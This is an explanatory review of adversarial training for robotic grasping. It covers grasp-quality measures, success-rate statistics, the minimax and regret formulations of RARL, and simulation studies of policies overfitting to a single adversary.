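# Adversarial training for robotic grasping: generated objects, disturbing agents and real-world success

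## How robots learn to grasp and how success is measured

In robotic grasping, a robot must take hold of an object and keep hold of it while the arm moves. This is hard because a camera shows only part of the object, and the robot cannot directly sense weight, slipperiness or balance until its fingers have closed. Many current systems therefore learn from large numbers of attempts. A grasping policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into a grasp or a sequence of hand movements.

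Adversarial training is one way to make such a policy more robust. Researchers add an opponent, called the adversary, that is meant to make the policy fail, and they train the policy, called the protagonist, on the failures the adversary finds. They hope that a robot that can hold on to a bottle while something pulls at it will also drop fewer bottles in ordinary use. This may or may not be true, and the relevant experiments are small and hard to compare. Interpreting them requires some understanding of what a grasp is, what different teams count as a success, and how uncertain a success rate based on twenty attempts is.

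### Grippers and grasps

The simplest common robot hand is the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that slide towards each other like the jaws of a vice. It can only squeeze and let go. *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) describes experiments with opposing robot arms on a Baxter robot whose gripper squeezes with at most 35 newtons, about the weight of three and a half kilograms.

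In a planar grasp, the robot always reaches straight down onto a table, so the position (x, y) on the table and the gripper's angle θ define the grasp. The neural network built by Pinto and Gupta's team takes a small patch of the camera image and estimates the probability that a grasp centred on that patch will work at each of 18 gripper angles, from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°. The angles stop short of 180° because turning a two-fingered gripper halfway round gives the same grasp. The robot scores many patches and can then pick the position and angle with the highest estimated probability.

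A robot that reaches only from above misses many possible grasps. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020), in *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset*, traced some failures of a top-down policy to objects with few holds available from that direction. A full hand pose is more general. It uses six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, so the gripper can approach from the side or at a slant. *GraspGen* (Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2025) generates such poses from a point cloud, the set of surface points that a depth camera records. A hand with several fingers also needs an angle for every joint, and its policy often issues a stream of joint commands instead of a single pose.

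### Grasp quality

Engineers could score grasps long before robots could learn them, and several adversarial methods still use the classical score to decide which objects are hard to grasp.

A finger can push on an object but cannot pull it. Friction resists sliding with a sideways force of at most μ times the inward push, where μ is the friction coefficient. The forces available at one contact therefore fill a cone. A force F applied at position p, measured from the centre of mass, also produces a torque τ = p × F. Force and torque together make a wrench, written ω = (F, τ/ρ), where ρ is a length that puts the two on a common scale.

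Roa and Suárez (2014), in *Grasp quality measures*, lay out the rest of the construction. Replace each friction cone by a pyramid with a few edges, compute the wrench that a unit force along each edge would produce, and take the smallest convex body that contains all those wrenches. This body, P, is the grasp wrench space: everything the fingers can do to the object when their forces add up to at most one unit. If the zero wrench lies strictly inside P, the fingers can answer a small disturbance from any direction, a property called force closure. The Ferrari-Canny quality of the grasp is the distance from zero to the nearest point on the boundary of P:

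$$Q = \min_{\omega \in \partial P} \lVert \omega \rVert$$

Q is also the radius of the largest ball around zero that fits inside P. *UNCLE-Grasp* (2026), a study of strawberry picking, describes it as the size of the smallest disturbance, in any direction, that brings the grasp to its stability limit. If a robot holds a hammer by the end of the handle, its fingers may resist a straight pull well but give way when the heavy head twists the handle between them. The weak resistance to twisting then determines Q, however well the fingers resist the pull.

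Q is already a worst-case score, and the standard objection to it also applies to adversarial training. The primer *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping* (2016) calls the measure too conservative in general, because it rates a grasp against every conceivable disturbance, while the disturbances that occur in practice form a much smaller set. A grasp with a low Q may work well for lifting a cup off a table. Q also depends on the reference point used to compute torques and on the choice of ρ, neither of which affects whether the object falls.

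The formula also assumes a single known value of the friction coefficient μ, but the real value varies. *FIRMGrasp* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) computed the score for 1,599 grasps by two multi-fingered hands and compared it with the results of simulated tests. Given one grasp that succeeded and one that failed, the score ranked the successful one higher with probability 0.53 in a shaking test and 0.67 in a picking test, where chance is 0.50. The paper's own version, which computes the score at the average of the worst friction values in an assumed range, reached 0.63 and 0.78, which is better but far from a reliable forecast. A study that generates "difficult" objects by searching for low Ferrari-Canny quality, as the one behind the evolved object set did, still has to check on a physical robot that the objects are difficult.

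### Learning from lifts, and the weak label

In self-supervised learning, the robot labels its own training data. It photographs the table, tries a grasp, reads a sensor to determine the outcome, and stores the picture, the grasp and the outcome without human help. The method needs many attempts. An earlier project by Pinto and Gupta took 50,000 tries and 700 hours of robot time, and a group at Google ran between 6 and 14 arms in parallel to collect 800,000 tries.

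Training then adjusts the network so that its predicted probability p agrees with the recorded label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Averaged over many attempts, this penalty is smallest when p equals the fraction of similar grasps labeled successful. The network therefore learns to estimate how often the sensor registers success, and this estimate is less useful when the sensor is inaccurate.

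The sensor is often crude. A force reading in the gripper shows that the fingers have closed on something, but Pinto and colleagues point out that this often labels an unstable grasp as successful. For example, a robot can hold a plastic bottle by the cap or around the body. Both holds stop the fingers from closing fully, so both are labelled 1 every time, and training pushes both predictions towards certainty. The data cannot be used to tell which hold will survive a trip across the room, and collecting more of the same kind does not help.

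A success test that passes weak grasps can be improved in two ways. One is to make the test stricter. In the final evaluation of the Baxter experiments, a grasp counted only if the robot lifted the object 30 centimetres. Murali and colleagues label the gripper grasps in their training data by shaking the object in a simulator, using the same routine for every grasp, and checking that the fingers still have a stable hold afterwards. The other way is to let an adversary choose the disturbance most likely to break each grasp. The best reason to expect adversarial training to help ordinary grasping is that it corrects bad labels. This also suggests that part of any gain might come from the stricter test alone, without an adversary.

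### Simulation and the real robot

Physical attempts are slow, so much training happens in simulators. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of multi-fingered hands, counts 113 papers with learned methods. Of these, 54 train by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) in a simulator that also supplies facts the robot could never sense directly, such as the object's exact mass. Sim-to-real transfer refers to how well the resulting policy works on a physical robot.

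It is hard to predict how well a policy will transfer from simulation to a real robot, because grasping depends on contact, which simulators only approximate. Simulated bodies can sink slightly into each other, and a policy can come to rely on that. Simulation can also underestimate a policy. Abuelsamen cites one manipulation policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm at the same task. A result obtained only in simulation is therefore mainly evidence of how a policy performs in that simulator.

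The standard remedy is domain randomization. The simulator draws friction, mass, shape or other properties at random for each training episode, in the hope that the range will cover real conditions. Morrison's team mention earlier work in which a policy trained on random assemblies of simple convex shapes could grasp real objects. Domain randomization is the natural competitor to an adversary. Both widen the range of situations that the protagonist meets in training, but only an adversary selects the situations that currently cause failure. An experiment that compares adversarial training only with training without variation cannot show that this selection mattered.

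### Three kinds of adversary

Adversaries for grasping come in three forms. The first is an object generated to be hard to grasp. A search procedure or a generative model produces shapes that the current policy has trouble holding or that have low computed grasp-quality scores, and researchers use these shapes for training, testing or both. The second is an agent that disturbs the object after the robot has picked it up. For example, one arm of a robot may shake or snatch what the other has grasped, or a person may tug at it. The third is a learned agent that exists only in simulation. It applies forces directly to the object or the hand, and can choose when, in what direction and how hard to push, within limits that the experimenters set.

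### Four things that "success" can mean

A claim that adversarial training "improves grasping" may refer to any of four measurements. Nominal success is the share of grasps that succeed when nothing disturbs the robot or deforms the object. It is most informative on held-out objects, which were absent from the training set. Success against the training adversary is the share of grasps that hold against the opponent the robot trained with. Success against a fresh adversary, one the robot did not face in training, shows whether its robustness extends beyond that opponent. A fresh adversary may be trained separately, for example, or trained afterwards against the finished policy. The fourth measurement is success under real disturbances that nobody optimized, such as a knock against a shelf, a jerk of the arm, a wet surface or a passer-by bumping the table.

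These can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. A robot picks up kitchen items, and its training adversary is a second arm that always pulls sideways. The protagonist learns to seize every object low down and around its thickest part, which resists a sideways pull nicely. But some thick parts are wider than the gripper can open, and with flat objects the fingertips hit the table before they close. Suppose the true rates, per 100 attempts on held-out objects, are these:

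| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal success | 90 | 80 |
| Success against the training adversary | 45 | 64 |
| Success against a fresh adversary, which has learned to twist | 40 | 38 |
| Success under ordinary knocks and jerks | 78 | 74 |

The robot has become much better at resisting its adversary but worse at the tasks it would need to do in a kitchen. The choice of denominator can make this result look better. Before training, the robot lifted 90 objects and held on to 45 of them (50%) when the adversary pulled. Afterwards, it lifted 80 and held on to 64 (80%). A paper that reported only the percentage of lifted objects that survived the pull would show a gain of 30 percentage points and leave out the ten objects the robot no longer picks up.

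The opposite outcome is equally plausible. If the original policy often held bottles by the cap and dropped them halfway up, training against an adversary that punishes weak holds would raise all four numbers. Only experiments can determine which outcome occurs, and their results need to include both nominal success and success under attack.

The gap between real policies can change with the test conditions. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, compared robot policies first trained on many tasks and then tuned to one with policies trained from scratch on that one task. Of 16 simulated tasks, the tuned policies did significantly better on 3 under nominal conditions and on 10 when the team changed the conditions from those seen in training. The study involved no adversary, but a reader who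 saw only the first count would think the extra training was worth much less than a reader who saw only the second.

Teams define a successful grasp differently. Abuelsamen found one paper that required the hand to hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds and another that accepted half a second in simulation. An 80% success rate under one rule is not equivalent to 80% under the other, so comparisons are trustworthy only within a single study, where both policies are tested under the same rule.

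### How to read a success rate

Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts. The observed rate is 80%, but a somewhat better or worse policy could easily have produced the same count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. It comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For s successes in n independent attempts, with p̂ = s/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval has the endpoints

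$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 16 successes in 20 attempts, this gives about 58% to 92%, and for 80 in 100, about 71% to 87%. Ten attempts provide hardly any information. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates every possible result for ten attempts, and 8 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. Even 10 in 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

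Comparing two policies is harder, since both rates are uncertain. Such a comparison can go wrong in two ways, as Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, explain. A false positive declares the new policy better when it is not, and a false negative misses a real improvement. Statisticians conventionally hold the false-positive rate at 5% and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is there. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent trials needed per policy is then roughly

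$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, a figure that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also gives. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

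Robotics experiments rarely include that many trials. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number for a manipulation experiment at 10 to 60. Of the 89 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that report a real-robot experiment, 19 do not give the number of trials, and among those that give a count for each task or condition, the most common is ten. At twenty trials per condition, two methods whose success rates differ by twenty points are not statistically distinguishable. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to separate policies less than ten points apart, but by the formula above even that is too few for most such gaps. A small study that finds no harm to nominal success from adversarial training has usually ruled out only a very large drop.

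All these figures assume independent trials, but grasping trials usually are not independent. If a robot can always pick up a mug and never a whisk, ten tries on each will yield ten successes in twenty, but the experiment has sampled only two objects. Morrison and colleagues made 20 attempts on each of 49 printed objects and found that success rates varied widely between objects. Under a rule from survey statistics, n tries are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of tries per object and r is the correlation between tries on the same object. For ten tries on each of ten objects and r = 0.5, the hundred tries are equivalent to about 18. The number of objects therefore matters more than the number of tries when estimating how a policy will do on new objects. Abuelsamen estimates that measuring such a rate to within ten percentage points takes about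 93 objects. Of the 113 surveyed papers, 40 state how many unseen objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer.

Starting conditions matter as much as objects do. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. The overall success rates were close, at 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another, so testing each policy on a different mix of arrangements could have produced a large but meaningless difference. After the laboratory was reorganized, one of the policies went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8 from the same arrangements. Comparing success rates measured weeks apart, before and after training, is therefore a poor basis for claims about the training's effect.

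Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise researchers to write down the success criterion in advance, start each policy from the same conditions, and alternate between policies within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. The Toyota team followed this approach, with 50 real-world attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition. Matching starting conditions can also reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 93 trials per policy without matching, but 57 matched pairs if the two policies get different results from 30% of the starting conditions.

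Sequential tests let the experimenter check the evidence after every trial and stop once it suffices, without inflating the false-positive rate. The version by Snyder and colleagues cut the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests. It can also use graded scores instead of success or failure. Abuelsamen reports one comparison in which establishing the same difference took 80 trials scored as success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score. For grasping, an obvious score would be the pulling force at which the object comes loose.

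## What game theory predicts about training against an adversary

Training against an adversary is a game in the mathematical sense, so game theory can predict some of its effects. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) set out the standard formulation, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a year after the experiments with opposing robot arms. They tested it on simulated pendulums and walking robots, but it applies to grasping with little change.

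### The RARL game

Two players, a protagonist and an adversary, act in the same simulated world. At each time step, both observe the state, which for grasping would include the hand's joint angles and the object's position and speed. Each then picks an action from a different set. The protagonist might choose joint commands, while the adversary might apply a force of up to 5 newtons to the object in any direction. The simulator computes the next state from both actions, then gives the protagonist a reward r and the adversary −r. This is called a zero-sum game because the two rewards always sum to zero.

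Write μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and R(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected total reward. If the reward is 1 for an object still in the hand at the end and 0 otherwise, R is the probability of holding on. The minimax objective is to choose the policy whose result is best when the adversary does its worst:

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; R(\mu,\nu)$$

Solving the game exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, so RARL approximates the solution by training the two policies in turns. Both policies start random. The algorithm freezes the adversary, then repeatedly runs a batch of attempts and adjusts the protagonist to raise its reward. It then freezes the protagonist and adjusts the adversary to lower that reward. The two phases repeat until neither policy changes much. Pinto and colleagues keep retraining the adversary because a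 protagonist could overfit to a fixed one.

### Modelling errors as forces

RARL assumes that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. If real friction is higher than simulated friction, for example, the difference acts as a force against the robot's direction of motion. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) similarly argue in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* that a robot heavier than its model behaves as if an adversary were pushing against it.

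For a held object, a pull can be exactly equivalent to an error in the simulator. If the real object is heavier than the simulated one by Δm, the fingers must supply an extra force of Δm(g + a) to accelerate it upwards at a, where g is 9.8 m/s². An extra 200 grams, lifted at 2 m/s², loads the fingers just as a downward pull of about 2.4 newtons would. An error in friction works similarly up to the point of slipping. Two fingers that each press with 35 newtons can support 2μ × 35 newtons, so if μ drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the limit falls from 35 newtons to 28, which reduces the margin by as much as a 7-newton pull would.

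Other errors do not act like a pull on the object. If the camera misjudges where a glass stands and the fingers close on air, practice at resisting tugs does not help. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that any given type of adversary can imitate only certain physical changes, which may not include the ones the robot later meets.

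### How strong to make the adversary

Engineers designed controllers for the worst disturbance long before RARL. In H-infinity control they judge a controller by its worst-case gain. Let w_k be the disturbance at step k and y_k the resulting error, for instance how far the object has slipped in the fingers. The squared H-infinity norm, in the form that Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give, is

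$$\|T\|_\infty^2=\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\sum_k \|y_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|w_k\|^2}$$

This norm is the largest ratio of error to disturbance that any pattern of pushes can produce. If it is small, small disturbances cause only small errors, whatever their timing or direction. RARL also considers the worst case, but it trains an opponent to find it instead of calculating it, and it caps the opponent's force instead of bounding the ratio.

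Pinto and colleagues also connect the adversary to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a policy meets ten equally common surface conditions. It keeps its grip 95% of the time in eight of them, 40% in the ninth and 20% in the tenth. Its average is 82%, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the two worst conditions, 30%. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the expected result after an opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes, multiplying the probability of any one outcome by at most 1/α.

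The force cap in RARL, like α, controls how bad the protagonist's training outcomes are. With a cap of zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising the cap makes the outcomes worse, and if the adversary is strong enough to tear away any object, the protagonist has nothing to learn. The analogy with α is loose, however. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves an exact equivalence between CVaR and an adversary whose budget covers the whole attempt, so the worst cannot happen at every step. RARL's cap applies separately to each step, so its adversary can pull at full strength throughout.

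### Two grasps and a third

An invented example shows which grasps the minimax objective favours. A robot can pick up a jug with grasp A or B, and an adversary then pulls the jug sideways or downwards. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The table gives the probability that the robot keeps hold of the jug with A, B, a third grasp, C, and a random mix of A and B.

| Grasp | Sideways pull | Downward pull | Worse of the two | No pull |
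|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Suppose at first that only A and B are available. There is then no pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed choices from which neither side can gain by switching alone. If the robot uses A, the adversary does best to pull downwards, and the robot then does better to switch to B. Against B, the adversary does better to pull sideways, and the robot then does better to switch back to A. The robot can guarantee itself at most 0.4 with a fixed grasp, by using B. The adversary can hold the robot to no less than 0.8 with a fixed pull, by pulling downwards. These two numbers would be equal if a pure equilibrium existed.

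In a mixed equilibrium, the robot and the adversary can choose at random. If the robot uses grasp A with probability p, it holds on with probability 0.4 + 0.5p under a sideways pull and 0.8 − 0.5p under a downward pull. Both probabilities equal 0.6 at p = 0.4. An adversary that pulls each way half the time limits the robot to 0.6 with either grasp. Neither side can do better, so 0.6 is the value of the game.

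Tessler and colleagues prove that randomness can be necessary in continuous control too. In their example, the robot and the adversary each choose a number between −1 and 1, the executed action is a weighted average of the two, and the reward is the square of that action. If the adversary's choice has a weight of one quarter, the robot can guarantee a reward of only 0.25 with a fixed action, but at least 0.5625 on average if it chooses between −1 and 1 by coin toss.

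If we add grasp C, which holds with probability 0.7 under either pull, it becomes the minimax choice because 0.7 beats 0.6. But when nothing pulls, C succeeds with probability only 0.75, compared with 0.95 for A and B. This loss of 0.2 in nominal success doesn't affect the minimax objective, because 0.75 is still above C's worst case.

### When the cost becomes a gain

Ordinary lifting and carrying also disturb the object. Suppose a fraction d of ordinary attempts include a jolt as hard as the adversary's pulls, half of them sideways and half downward. The success rate is then 0.95 − 0.35d for both A and B, and 0.75 − 0.05d for C. C is better only if d is greater than two thirds. Switching to C lowers the success rate in ordinary use by 11 percentage points at d = 0.3 and raises it by 7 points at d = 0.9.

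The direction of the jolts also matters. If they are all downward, A's success rate is 0.95 − 0.65d, which falls below C's once d passes one third. B's is 0.95 − 0.15d, which is higher than C's for every d. A robot trained on the weak labels of a grip sensor cannot tell A from B and may have settled on A. If it did, it succeeds 62.5% of the time at d = 0.5, and adversarial training that moved it to C would raise the rate to 72.5%. But a robot trained on ordinary lifts, with labels that record whether the jug stayed in the hand, would learn B and reach 87.5%.

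Whether adversarial training helps, and by how much, therefore depends on what it is compared with. It can do better than training on weak labels but worse than training on realistic disturbances. It is most attractive when nobody knows what the realistic disturbances are.

### The wind that stops

In the jug example, training the robot and the adversary in turns might never find C. If each side adapts fully to the other's latest choice, the robot alternates between A and B forever, because A works better than C against a sideways pull and B works better than C against a downward one.

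Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. Against a single adversary whose behavior is fixed, the robot can learn which way the wind will blow in each situation and push against it. When the wind stops, the robot still pushes and may become unstable. A robotic hand trained against one predictable sideways pull could likewise learn to press the other way, and tip the object over when the pull is absent.

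Adding random noise to the adversary's actions does not solve this. Standard policies draw each action from a bell curve around a single value. If the curve is narrow, the robot can still predict the push, and if it is wide, the pushes largely cancel out over an attempt. Neither prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind whose direction it cannot know beforehand.

Vinitsky and colleagues instead train a population of adversaries and draw one at random for each attempt. If the robot learns to counter one of them, another can still disrupt it by pushing in a different direction. In the jug example, if half the adversaries pulled sideways and half pulled downward, A and B would each score 0.6 and C would score 0.7, so C would become the best reply. In their simulations, policies trained against populations were harder for new adversaries to exploit.

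### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose training does reach an equilibrium, in which the protagonist's policy is μ* and the value of the game is v*. Then R(μ*, ν) ≥ v* for every adversary ν in the allowed set. If that set includes an adversary that applies no force, v* is also a lower bound on nominal success. A policy can meet this bound and still have much lower nominal success than other policies. C's is 0.75, which is above the bound of 0.7 but far below what A and B achieve.

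The bound covers only disturbances in the set. In the jug example, those are two pulls and their mixtures, so a twist of the handle could defeat C every time. A learned adversary also may not find the worst disturbance inside the set. Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that such methods in practice try a finite number of cases, and the worst case may lie between them. The success rate against any particular adversary is therefore only an upper limit on the policy's worst-case success rate, so a weak adversary can make a fragile policy look robust.

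Theory also does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The RARL derivation assumes that the result is the same whichever player optimizes first. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, point out that this assumption generally fails when the policies are neural networks, because the reward is then an irregular function of the network parameters.

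### When training does not settle

Training by turns can fail even in one of the simplest settings in control theory, with linear motion and quadratic costs. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single number x as the state, which the robot tries to keep near zero. The robot's policy is one number K and the adversary's is one number L. At each step x is multiplied by

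$$2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$$

so the system is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The adversary has no force cap but pays a cost for the force it uses. An equilibrium exists at about K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

If training starts at K = −4.6 with no adversary, the factor is 0.63 and x shrinks quickly. On its turn, the adversary keeps gaining by raising L, and once L passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit. A more robust start, K = −6.6, stays stable through the adversary's first turn, which ends at about L = −2.56. But on the robot's own turn, with L frozen, K moves into the unstable region. The frozen adversary pushes harder as x grows and incurs a larger penalty for doing so, so a robot with weak enough control gains by letting x grow. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so noisy data cannot explain either failure.

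They also prove that a different schedule converges to the equilibrium. For each K, the algorithm finds the adversary's full best reply, then changes K by one small step. The proof assumes that the initial policy already withstands its own worst-case adversary, a condition they express as an H-infinity norm below 1. The proof does not extend to grasping, where contact forces switch on and off abruptly, but it suggests starting adversarial training from a policy that already grasps fairly securely.

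Training can still go wrong when the adversary's force is capped, as in RARL. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy, and that this mismatch can even reduce robustness. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary kept driving a simulated walker towards collapse, where the walker had little to learn. The equivalent in grasping is an adversary that knocks the object away at first touch, so that the robot never practises holding it.

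Several remedies restrain the adversary. Wu and colleagues weaken it when the protagonist is already close to failure. Lee and Lee reward it for the ratio of the protagonist's cost to the squared size of the disturbance, so a larger disturbance increases the reward only if the cost grows by a larger factor than the squared size. They state that this ratio has the form of the H-infinity norm but not its guarantee.

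### Letting the adversary move second

Huang and colleagues change the order of play by modelling training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds. They do this because a robot's policy is fixed before it is tested in the world. In the jug example, a leader restricted to fixed grasps compares the worst cases of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 and immediately picks C, the grasp with the highest.

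To train such a leader, the algorithm has to account for how the adversary's reply changes when the protagonist does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a small example. The protagonist chooses x to raise the product xy, and the adversary chooses y to lower it. If each follows its own gradient, (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) without settling there. A protagonist that anticipates one adversary step of size η instead maximizes x(y − ηx). The gradient with respect to x is then y − 2ηx, and the extra term, −2ηx, pulls x back towards zero.

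The full calculation takes a lot of computation for large networks, because it uses second derivatives whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters. In general, it also finds only a local equilibrium. The objective remains pessimistic under the new order of play, because the follower still looks for the most damaging reply, whereas accidental disturbances such as a bump against a shelf are not chosen to do the most damage.

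### Regret in place of the worst case

Suppose the adversary in the jug example can also give a violent yank that no grasp survives. Every grasp now has a worst case of zero, and the minimax objective can no longer rank them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by scoring regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the protagonist's own. Since the best achievable result is usually unknown, they train a second policy, the antagonist, under the same conditions and use its result as an estimate:

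$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

Here U is the total reward. The adversary earns this difference, so it gains nothing from an impossible task and looks for conditions in which the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails.

Regret also measures the success lost when there is no pull. The best grasp then succeeds 95% of the time, so C has a regret of 0.20. C's regret is also 0.20 under a sideways pull, 0.10 under a downward pull and zero under the yank. Its largest regret is 0.20, compared with 0.50 for both A and B, so C is still the best fixed grasp, but any further loss of success with no pull would raise its largest regret. Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks in which success and failure are clearly separated. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimizing the largest regret selects a policy that does so too.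 Neither the plain minimax objective nor domain randomization has this property.

Huang and colleagues combine the minimax and regret objectives. Their adversary maximizes α times the protagonist's loss plus (1 − α) times the best achievable result. Setting α = 1 gives minimax and α = 0.5 gives regret, so α controls how pessimistic the training is.

Training on the objects that produce the most regret can stall learning when the robot cannot observe a property that affects the grasp. For example, two sealed boxes might look identical but be weighted at opposite ends. Each box can be grasped, but a robot that sees only the outside cannot tell which grasp will work, so some regret is unavoidable. The adversary may then keep presenting these boxes, because no other objects produce as much regret. The robot stops improving on other tasks even though it could still learn to do them better, a problem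 that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls regret stagnation.

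## Simulation experiments on overfitting to the adversary

A protagonist that trains against one opponent may learn little beyond how to beat that opponent. Most tests of how often this happens use simulated robots that run, hop or balance, and only a few involve grasping.

### RARL on pendulums and running robots

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL in 2017 on five standard control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, none of which involved grasping. In InvertedPendulum, a cart has to keep a pole upright. In the other four, a robot has to move forward. HalfCheetah and Walker2d do this on two legs, Hopper on one, and Swimmer by wriggling through a thick liquid. The adversary pushed at points the researchers had picked in advance, such as Hopper's foot or HalfCheetah's torso and feet.

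For each task, the team trained 50 policies from different random starting points. The baseline was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no adversary. RARL used TRPO to update both the robot's policy and the adversary's. The table gives the total reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Task | TRPO | RARL | Change |
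|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | +6.9% |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 | +8.0% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −0.7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |

With RARL, the best score rose on two tasks and hardly changed on the other three. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on all four tasks with a moving robot, including Hopper, where its results also varied much less from run to run. So on Hopper, adversarial training produced good policies more often but did not improve the best one.

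Pinto and colleagues then took policies trained at the standard simulator settings and tested them with a heavier or lighter body, or with more or less friction. Those trained with RARL generally kept more of their reward. The adversary's behaviour may explain this. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed in ways that counteracted gravity and reduced friction, so the robot had in effect trained on a slippery floor.

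In another test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies again did better, which the team attributed to the policies' earlier training against similar adversaries.

The baseline policies had met no disturbances at all in training, so RARL's gains could have come simply from being pushed.

### The swap test

Vinitsky and colleagues tested directly for overfitting in 2020. They trained Hopper, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant with no adversary, one, three or five, using ten random starting points for each. Each adversary adds numbers to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum, whereas RARL's adversaries push on the body.

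The swap test paired the protagonist from one training run with the adversary from another, with 20 attempts per pairing. The runs had the same task and the same limits on the adversary, and differed only in their random starting points. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against the adversary from any other run. Agents trained against three adversaries generally avoided this drop, whichever run the adversaries came from.

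This failure is easy to miss because the reward at the end of training, which was high in these runs, comes from attempts against the familiar adversary.

The three adversaries may have been weaker opponents, because each took part in only about a third of the attempts, and this could explain the good result. Vinitsky and colleagues concede this, but respond that the three-adversary agents also do better in tests with no adversary. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, note another limit of the swap test. An adversary from another run learned to beat a different protagonist, so it was not trained to exploit the weaknesses of the one it now faces. A protagonist that passes the swap test could therefore still lose to a newly trained adversary, although failing the test is strong evidence of overfitting.

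Czempin and Gleave trained such adversaries in two simple two-player games. In Laser Tag, agents that had practised against copies of themselves for 25 million steps lost to an adversary that had trained against them for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Agents that had practised against 20 to 80 different opponents took longer to beat, and larger populations of opponents generally helped more, but training with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps in total. In the other game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant benefit.

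They also describe an earlier experiment by Gleave's team, in which an agent received extra training against one fully trained adversary. The agent became robust to that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it. The agent also did worse against an ordinary opponent than it had before the extra training.

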